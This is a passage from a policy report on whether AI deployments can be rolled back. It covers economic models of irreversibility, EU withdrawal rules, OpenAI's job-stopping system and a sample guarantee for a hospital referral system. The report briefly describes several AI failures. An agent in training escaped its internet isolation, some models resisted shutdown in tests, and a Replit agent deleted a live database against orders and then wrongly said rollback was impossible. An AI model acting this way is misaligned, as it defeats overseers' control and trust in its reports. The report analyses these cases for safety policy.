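### 2. Those mechanisms act on AI deployments

Some of the six mechanisms have close equivalents in AI, and others have only weak ones.

| Mechanism | An earlier case | The nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Chlordecone stays in the soil for decades | A retired model's answers stay in other models' training data |
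| Reproduction | Escaped bentgrass kept seeding itself | Weak: weights do not breed, but people make and share retrained versions |
| Copies | Holders of Facebook data certified deletions that were incomplete | LLaMA's weights stayed online after Meta's takedown notices |
| Changed users | People still followed the accounts X's algorithm had shown them | GPT-4o's users got OpenAI to bring it back within a day |
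| Dependence | Farmers sold their tilling equipment once glyphosate worked | The Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Claude |
| Missing means | StocaMine's tunnels closed around the waste | Partial: Anthropic could not identify foreign users, so it had to cut off everyone |

A developer can switch off hosted software centrally, which isn't possible with toads released into the wild. Copies and reproduction therefore wouldn't prevent a rollback as long as nobody steals the weights. But switching off a model doesn't reverse changes in its users or their dependence on it. An office that replaced staff with the model would still lack the people who used to do the work.

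The reply is also stronger for some releases than for others. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a theoretical model of an AI company that chooses between cheap, easily reversed "patches" and expensive "pivots" that are harder to reverse. The paper does not test the model on release data, but the distinction fits OpenAI's experience. Reversing the flattering update of April 2025 took about a day, and users hardly had to do anything. Replacing GPT-4o altogether in August was a pivot, and OpenAI had to partly undo it. A developer that has reversed a hundred patches has good evidence that it can reverse the next one, but much less evidence that it can reverse the release of a new generation of models.

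### 3. Developers' promises usually cover withdrawal alone

OpenAI and Anthropic tell customers in their documentation when a model will stop answering requests, and Anthropic commits to a period of notice. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of retired models, which lets it bring a model back. None of these promises covers harm from advice people have already followed, or the cost of rebuilding a customer's work around another model. The evidence that this is usual comes only from the documents of a few large developers, since nobody seems to have surveyed such promises across the industry.

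A developer could answer that withdrawal is enough because one model readily replaces another. In support of this, customers who lost Fable 5 after three days seem to have coped well with Opus 4.8. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) offers a way to judge when this holds. In Tewari's framework, a company that has installed an AI system gets a fraction ρ of any later improvement without paying for a new installation. Suppose the best model scores 100 when the company installs its system and a later one scores 200. If ρ is 0.3, the company's system reaches only 130. If ρ is 1, the company can swap in the new model and get the full gain.

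Tewari, a venture investor, was writing about upgrades and based the analysis on assumptions instead of measurements. But the features that raise ρ should also make an AI model easier to withdraw. These include keeping data and workflow software separate from the model, not tying the work closely to one model's behaviour, and having tests that can be run on any supplier's model. The Pentagon's ρ was low wherever developers had to redo the integrations around Claude. Customers can also lower ρ without the model's developer knowing, so the developer can't promise a smooth replacement. Switching models, as the Pentagon did, also doesn't fix a flaw that the old and new models share.

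Developers can fairly say that nobody should promise to repair harms they cannot yet describe. Promising only to withdraw a technology is honest as long as nobody takes it as a promise to repair the harm. Andy Jassy confused the two in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2024, where he treated the power to withdraw a technology as the power to undo its effects.

### 4. People who believe a technology is reversible deploy it earlier and test it less

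Economic theory gives a good reason to expect this. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), pointed out that whoever makes an irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on what they would have learned by waiting. Economists call the value of keeping that chance the quasi-option value.

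The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or leave standing for another period. The numbers below are illustrative. Farming earns 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The standing forest earns 20 in the first period. In the second, it earns 300 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 40 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the owner learns which is true only after the first period.

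| Choice today | If the forest is valuable | If it is ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it for good | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Keep it for now, then decide | 320 | 140 | 230 |
| Clear it now, if clearing could be undone fully and free of charge | 380 | 200 | 290 |

An owner who compares only the first two choices will clear the forest, because 200 is more than 190. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner then clears the forest only if it turns out to be ordinary. The extra 30 is the quasi-option value.

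The last row shows the effect of a rollback claim. If the owner could restore the forest, clearing it at once would be the best choice. An owner who wrongly believes the forest can be restored also clears it at once, expecting 290, but gets 200. This is 30 less than waiting would have earned, even though the owner reasoned correctly from the false belief.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It models a planner who decides how much AI society should adopt in each of two periods and can discover harm only by adopting some. Suppose that the harm, if it exists, is four times the benefit and that both periods matter equally. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully from the start when the chance of harm is below 40%. If it is irreversible, that limit falls to about 14%, above which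 the planner should start smaller or not at all. (The 2024 draft prints a wrong sign in the formula for the reversible case, but 40% follows from its equations.) A planner who wrongly assumes that adoption is reversible could therefore adopt fully at nearly three times the acceptable risk.

#### Whether people behave this way

The evidence on real behaviour is thinner than the theory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will take a less irreversible position today. Shoppers also seem to respond to reversibility. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined 21 papers and found that lenient return policies raise purchases more than they raise returns.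 However, returning a purchase is very different from withdrawing an AI model.

By contrast, Peer and Acquisti found in *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information* that people who were told they could later revise or retract what they disclosed shared less than a comparison group. The offer may have reminded them that disclosure carried a risk. If so, an explicit rollback claim could make users more careful, and an unstated assumption of reversibility may be more dangerous.

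The FDA's accelerated approval programme is the best institutional evidence, because the agency deliberately accepts weaker proof that a drug works. Tibau and colleagues report that the programme brings important drugs to patients about three years earlier. Of the 102 cancer uses that later won full approval, the agency first approved 86 on trials that mainly measured how many patients' tumours responded, and only one on a trial that mainly measured survival. For 21 of the 102, the confirmatory trial had not started at the time of first approval. These took a median of 5.6 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.8 years for the rest.

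Withdrawal was also slow. The 30 withdrawn uses had been on the market for a median of 3.8 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn uses that the FDA had approved on trials with no comparison group. These stayed on the market for five years on average, and one stayed for ten. Patients with few other treatments may still be better off under this system, and confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the drugs that helped most. But the programme shows that a regulator that can withdraw approval will approve earlier on less evidence.

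There seems to be no study of whether AI developers test less when they know they can revert. OpenAI released its flattering update despite its testers' doubts, but nothing public shows that the ability to revert was the reason. Believing that a decision can be reversed can also make people more cautious. Officials suspended Fable 5 on disputed evidence partly because they could soon lift the suspension. The premise that AI developers take less care when they think they can revert is therefore plausible but unproven. The conclusion holds without it, because an unproven claim of reversibility is weak evidence whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. But if the claim doesn't change behaviour, less depends on getting it right.

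#### The cost of waiting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended early release, saying of AI's risks that the "only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Not deploying can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while regulators wait for better data on a treatment. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) make the same point about pollution in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, since failing to act can permanently damage a lake. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. Calling a harm irreversible therefore does not by itself settle whether to release a technology early or wait.

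Delay also has no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime, according to the OECD guide. The main disagreement among economists who have modelled AI is over how that learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption in a model where society learns about the risks as time passes. Gans assumes that people learn only by using AI, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing.

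Each side is probably right about different harms. Heavy use exposed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update within days, but doubling the number of users would not have made emotional reliance appear twice as fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes side effects like this, which become visible only with time.

Learning by use doesn't require releasing a system to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator either permit release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how fast a technology can grow, which regulators would adjust as evidence arrives. Both proposals limit what is lost by waiting and leave fewer people to move off a system if it has to be withdrawn. They also fit Altman's argument if the company releases to a small group first.

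The value of waiting also has limits. The OECD guide cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this quasi-option value mattered much less than properly pricing the forest's other benefits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexible choices holds more widely than economists had thought, but not in every case. A small chance of a modest harm won't justify a long delay just because the harm is permanent.

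### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much a rollback claim is worth:

expected harm = p × h × (D + W) + p × R

Here p is the chance that a system has a hidden flaw, and h is the harm the flaw does each month. D is the number of months before anyone detects it, W is the number of months it then takes to withdraw the system, and R is the lasting harm after withdrawal. All the numbers are invented. Let p be 0.1, h be 100 and D be 3.

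| Rollback | W | R | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and complete | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Slow, with nothing left to repair | 7 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow, with lasting harm | 7 | 300 | 130 |

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. The same flaw causes more than four times as much expected harm in the bottom row as in the top one, so anyone who assumes the top row when the bottom one is true will badly underestimate the harm. To reduce the bottom row's expected harm to 30 through testing alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 2.3%.

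Expected harm is still 30 with a perfect switch, because nobody uses the switch until someone notices the flaw. Cutting D, the time to notice, from three months to one reduces expected harm by 20 in every row. Developers who advertise how fast they can withdraw a model are describing W. If a model does harm unnoticed for a year, D is long however good the switch is.

The formula also shows how believing in reversibility discourages testing. Suppose three more months of tests would halve the chance of a flaw, but the delay would mean losing benefits worth 30. If rollback is immediate and complete, the tests reduce expected harm by only 15, so skipping them is sensible. If rollback is slow and the harm lasts, they reduce it by 65, which justifies the delay. A developer who wrongly believes rollback is immediate and complete will skip the tests, keeping the benefits worth 30 but adding 65 to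 the expected harm, most of which may fall on other people.

An evaluator who is unsure can give the claim partial credit. If q is the chance that the perfect rollback works, and failure would mean the bottom row, the expected harm is 130 − 100q, or 80 at even odds. A successful drill justifies raising q much more than a sentence in a policy document does.

The formula assumes that monthly harm is constant. If use instead falls steadily during a seven-month withdrawal, the middle row drops from 100 to 65. If use is still growing before anyone detects the flaw, the harm rises. The formula also leaves out benefits, so we can use it to compare two versions of a rollback, but we need more than the formula to decide whether to release the system.

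### Hosted models

The argument applies only partly to hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can withdraw a model within hours or days, and an evaluator should give that claim nearly full credit. But these withdrawals provide little evidence about customers. In the formula, W ends when the last harmful use ends, and a customer that depends on the model may press for exemptions or more time, as the Pentagon did for itself.

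The credit should also shrink as the model ages, because more customers come to depend on the model. A developer that wants the same credit later has to show that its customers can still manage without it. A developer that claims to have repaired the harm needs separate evidence, such as a record of finding and contacting the people affected.

### Open-weight models

The argument applies in full to models whose weights anyone can download. The publisher can take down its own page and stop supporting the model, but W for the file has no known end. With the illustrative numbers, five years of undiminished use after detection would bring the expected harm to 630, not counting any lasting harm. Most users will move to newer models well before then, but people who want the old model for its dangerous ability have the least reason to move.

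Publishers seldom claim to be able to recall a model, so the case for discounting such claims applies mainly to buyers and officials who assume that a ban would remove it. The argument also affects whether a developer should host a model before publishing its weights. A company can host a model for six months and then publish the weights, but it can't publish them and then go back to hosting the only copy. Hosting first lets the company learn about the model while it still has that choice.

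During the months before release, outside researchers can't study the weights, and firms that want their own copy must do without. The wait is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to look for flaws. The developer's tests should cover the model without its safeguards, because removing them from a published copy can be cheap.

### AI agents that act in the world

An agent is an AI system that writes answers and also takes actions, such as sending messages, moving money or changing files. Its developer can usually stop a hosted agent as quickly as a hosted chatbot. The two differ in R, because an agent can do permanent harm in a single step. *Metis AI* (2026) describes digital actions that take only a few keystrokes but whose legal, financial or reputational consequences spread through institutions and cannot be undone. Knight Capital's trading program was a simple forerunner, because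 stopping it could not have cancelled the trades it had already made.

*Metis AI* goes further and argues that systems built to maximise expected results will commit too early when a step is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's work suggests that this is not inevitable. The forest owner in the example maximises the expected result and still waits, because the calculation includes what the owner will learn. An agent that leaves future learning out of its calculation will act too soon, so developers can test for this fault.

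*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits an agent's expected harm into the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and how widely it spreads. It finds that catching harmful actions afterwards and being able to undo them cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Human review can still help prevent such harm if the reviewer can see and refuse an action before the agent takes it.

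The formula gives the same result. If staff can stop the agent the moment they detect the flaw but the lasting harm is still 300, the expected harm is 60. Half of that is harm done before detection and half is lasting harm, so a better switch can't reduce it. An agent may also do its harm in minutes, as Knight's program did, rather than over months as in the example.

Many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file if the agent saved one, and a shop may take back an unwanted order. Other actions are harder to undo, so an evaluator has to assess rollback separately for each kind of action. A developer who demonstrates that staff can stop an agent within a minute provides good evidence about W. But stopping the agent does not recover a payment already sent to a stranger's account, so a spending limit that the agent cannot change is better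 protection against that loss.

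## What a rollback guarantee for an AI system can promise

Legal duties to stop an AI system, like developers' own promises, mostly concern withdrawing it. Hardly any cover what an agent has already done, or staff having forgotten how to work without the system. A buyer who wants these covered has to write that into a contract.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed duties. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run inside medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must build the system so that the person overseeing it can override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An organisation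 using the system must suspend its use if the system seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights. National authorities can also order a withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

Under the Act, "withdrawal" only stops further supply, while "recall" means ending existing use or returning the system to its provider. A provider that switches off a hosted system for its customers has therefore recalled it without collecting anything. Both definitions cover any measure "aiming" at the result, so a provider must try to recover copies but need not succeed.

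These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that EU legislators agreed on in May 2026 delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it asked a provider to recall an open-weight model, the provider would face the same problem Meta did with LLaMA.

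The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, set a limit in advance on how much risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that limit, or soon will, they must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before going on. After a serious incident, they must tell the EU's AI Office what they have done or plan to do, with a first report due in 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the EU rules to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The code's weak point is that each company sets its own limit, and a generous limit makes withdrawal unlikely.

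None of these rules requires a provider to undo harm. The EU's revised product liability directive addresses harm by treating software as a product and letting people claim compensation for injury, damage and lost data. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Compensation can at best repair part of the harm, and the injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective and caused it.

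### OpenAI's 35 seconds and Microsoft's draft rule

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system that tracks its research jobs and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse. The delay comes from a cache that stores earlier permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it governs until it is working again.

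This switch is well designed because it needs no cooperation from the model and researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. But it covers only research jobs. The 35 seconds do not apply to OpenAI's public services, which the company has other ways of taking down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates research from use by staff and from public release, and the company relies on different protections at each stage.

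The time limit also starts only when somebody decides to stop the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking 3 minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. If most of that time was spent deciding, a switch that stops jobs within 35 seconds would have saved little of it.

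OpenAI had already tried to shorten this step. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an August rule requiring staff to halt a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September job ran about five times that long after the check began, so either the rule did not yet cover it or staff did not follow it. Stopping the job also did not retract the questions already sent.

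Some AI models, including Claude Opus 4, have resisted shutdown in tests. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code requires the company's own models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. The shutdown rule is useful, but it only describes how a model should behave, so an operator still needs a switch that works if the model disobeys.

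| Rule or commitment | Status in December 2026 | Withdrawal | Recovery of copies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Provider must try | Not required |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Commission can ask for it | Commission can ask for it | Not required |
| Code of practice | Voluntary | Required above the company's own limit | Recall "as necessary" | Not required |
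| OpenAI's Control Room | Running for research jobs | Within 35 seconds of a decision | Not covered | Not covered |
| Microsoft's draft code | Draft | Model must not resist | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these promises restoration.

### Rolling back an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists prompts, stored memory, tools and workflows among the parts that can change while the model stays the same. An operator who restores last week's model but keeps this week's memory has therefore restored only part of last week's agent. Even a complete rollback, in Lonkar's words, "restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions".

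Returning an agent to its earlier version can fail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. Each skill was a software module that they could upgrade separately. In the rollback test, they activated upgraded modules and then disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, delayed motors, a change in where objects appeared, or all three at once. Monitoring software had to detect the problem and restore the previous module.

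The researchers made 12 attempts under each of the four conditions and repeated the set five times, for 240 attempts in all. The arm returned to a safe, working state in 79.6% of them, so about 49 failed. Success rates were similar across conditions, from 78.3% to 81.7%.

We can't apply that figure directly to other systems. The simulator puts the arm back in position instantly, whereas a real arm might be gripping something when the rollback starts. The researchers also chose the faults themselves, and their software was a prototype, so a mature product might do better. The full procedure rejects an upgrade if it would make a later rollback harder. When the researchers recalculated the results without that check, the success rate fell to 58.3%, which is probably the most useful finding. They used the original logs and did not rerun the test, but the drop supports checking how an upgrade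 would affect rollback before switching to it.

### Classes of reversible action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes before the agent takes them, to help with rolling back what it has already done. Waghmare and Sufi published the proposal on 17 November with a register of 536 tools that agents can call, which is the source of the examples below.

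| Class | What people can get back | Example | Default rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code | Act, then report |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
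| R3, hard to recover | Perhaps everything, but only with outside help or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Not enough to make up for the action | Changing rows in a database | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent (or whoever it works for) can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. With a backup, a change to a private file can therefore belong in R1, but a sent e-mail still can't.

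Of the 536 tools, 203 change something. The register lists 115 of these (57%) as R4 and only 31 (15%) as R1. These are draft ratings made with AI help. Sufi, also using AI suggestions, reviewed a sample of 148 tools and agreed with the register on 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse and six as easier, so the register may be too optimistic. The low agreement also shows that two careful people could put the same action in different classes.

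In these experiments, having an undo command was weak evidence that an agent's changes could be safely reversed. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. In a Git test, a contributor saved a change after the agent had saved one. The standard undo command cancels the latest change, so it removed the contributor's and kept the agent's. An agent's mistake is therefore easiest to roll back immediately, before anyone has built on it.

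Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have made the agent ask permission. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have made the agent ask before all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule that asked before any change would have caught 18. The other 11 were caught because their rules treat web pages as a possible route for leaking data. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have asked 1,904 times, or about three times for every two tasks. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading, which the replay could not test.

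### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Its messages then described a rollback as impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

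The backup worked, so the data was not lost. But if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. Operators should therefore test what a backup can restore instead of relying on what the agent tells them. Separating the databases was the better safeguard, because the agent could then make the same mistake without touching live records. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes did not provide that protection.

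### A model guarantee for sorting hospital referrals

The following guarantee is for an invented deployment with illustrative figures. A hospital receives 400 referral letters from family doctors every working day. Eight nurses used to sort them, each reading about 50 a day. Now a hosted AI model reads each letter and puts the patient in an urgent, soon or routine queue. Three of the nurses still handle difficult cases, and the other five have moved to other posts. Staff can easily move a patient to a different queue, but they can't undo the weeks the patient has already waited.

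1. Scope. The hospital promises that it can stop the system and go back to sorting by hand. The promise covers the model, its instructions, its settings and the software that places patients in queues. It does not cover delays that patients have already had. The narrow wording avoids a gap like the one between NHTSA's public promise on air bags and its written rules.

2. Trigger. Nurses sort 20 letters a day by hand, without seeing the system's answer. The hospital stops the system if a doctor confirms that in four weeks it put two or more of these patients in a slower queue when they needed urgent care. It also stops the system if any patient comes to harm this way. OpenAI had no such test for flattery in April 2025, and Facebook had no untouched group to compare its users with.

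3. Who orders it. The nurse in charge of referrals can order a stop alone, at any hour. Only the medical director can order a restart, and the supplier has no say in either. Knight Capital had no such procedure, and a supplier may resist a withdrawal, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5.

4. Time limit. The system stops taking letters within 15 minutes of the order, and nurses sort all new ones by hand from the next working day. Within four weeks they also re-sort everything the system handled in the previous four weeks, starting with the routine queue. A second order does not restart the clock, as the Pentagon's second memo on Claude did.

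5. Fallback and staff practice. All eight nurses keep sorting letters by hand, about 12 each a week, and the five who moved return on the day of a stop. Without them, three nurses could sort only 150 letters a day and the backlog would grow by 250. The practice guards against the possible loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study pointed to.

6. Copies held by others. The hospital removes names and addresses before sending letters to the supplier, which must delete them after 30 days and may not train models on them. The hospital keeps a list of every company that receives a copy. It does not promise patients that it can recover them all, because signed deletion certificates proved little in Facebook's case.

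7. Effects that will remain. Some patients will have waited too long. The hospital records which version of the system sorted each letter, contacts every patient whose queue changes on re-sorting, and publishes the number it could not reach. OpenAI is not known to have looked for people affected by its flattering update, and Honda's 300 attempts to reach one owner show why the last number is needed.

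8. Reserved money. Before the system sorts its first letter, the hospital puts €228,000 in an account that can pay only for a rollback. StocaMine's fund grew only as waste arrived, so it was nearly empty when the business failed.

9. Expiry. The guarantee ends after twelve months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the hospital starts receiving more than 500 letters a day. The system then stops until the hospital has completed a new full rehearsal. Without that condition the hospital could simply keep renewing the guarantee, as EPA did with dicamba's licence.

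The trigger is strict enough to be useful. If a tenth of letters are urgent, the nurses check about 40 urgent ones every four weeks. A system that put 10% of urgent patients in a slower queue would trip the trigger within four weeks about 92% of the time. A system that misplaced 1% would trip it about 6% of the time, and the hospital would then lose some days of automatic sorting to a false alarm.

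The reserved sum covers two costs. Replacing the five returning nurses in their new posts for six months, at €300 a day each, costs €180,000. Reading and re-sorting four weeks of letters, 8,000 in all, takes 160 working days and costs €48,000. The weekly practice takes two days of nursing time a week and costs about €31,000 a year on top of the reserved sum.

Taking five nurses off the work saves about €375,000 a year before the supplier's fee, and the practice uses up roughly 8% of that. A hospital manager could still reasonably object that this is a lot of trouble for a referral system. But if the saving can't cover the cost of the practice, much of it came from running down the hospital's ability to do without the system. The legal duties would not protect that ability in the meantime. Software like this may count as a medical device, and the AI Act's high-risk rules would then not apply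 to it until August 2028.

The guarantee's first clause is weak because it depends on the hospital to hold itself to its promises, and a hospital short of money will be tempted to spend the reserve or cancel the practice sessions. An outside body, such as the hospital's regulator or insurer, would have to hold the reserve and see the practice records.

### What rehearsals can prove

Anyone who offers such a guarantee should report how many times they have tried it. Suppose a rollback fails with some unknown probability p each time. The chance of n rehearsals in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, we can ask which p would produce that record only 5% of the time:

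(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Rehearsals without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A single successful drill therefore proves very little, although a failed one can reveal a broken procedure. A hospital that rehearsed successfully every month of a one-year guarantee could claim only that the failure rate was probably below 22%. Successful weekly rehearsals would lower that limit to 5.6%. For long runs without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of rehearsals gives nearly the same limit.

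One failure in 20 rehearsals raises the upper bound from 14% to about 22%. If staff then fix the fault, the earlier rehearsals were of a different procedure, so the strict course is to start counting again. Managers may be tempted to avoid this by calling a failure a partial success. The hospital should therefore write down in advance what counts as a failure, for example a stop that takes more than 15 minutes or letters still unsorted at the end of the day.

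The formula also assumes that each rehearsal is a fair sample of the real event, and it usually isn't. Twenty drills on quiet Tuesday mornings are weak evidence about a rollback at a busier time. During a drill, nurses can work through lunch to keep up because they know the system will be back tomorrow, but they could not do that for six months. Drills are also announced, so they don't test the decision to stop, which was the hardest part of OpenAI's September incident.

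Real faults can also be ones nobody thought to rehearse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. Qin and colleagues tested each new module for the robot arm in isolation, then ran it alongside the old one on the same live inputs without letting it control anything. The second test found 40% of all the problems they detected, all of which the first test had missed.

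Restarting can fail too. According to a write-up on OpenAI's status page, a protective mechanism paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many servers out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. The hospital could have a similar problem if the system came back and tried to sort every letter that the nurses had already sorted by hand.

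The hospital can make its rehearsals more realistic by holding some without warning, planting a fault for staff to find, and practising the restart as well as the stop. The best test would be a full week of sorting by hand in winter, when the most letters arrive. But some patients would probably wait longer that week, so the hospital would have to decide how much delay it will accept to find out whether its fallback works.
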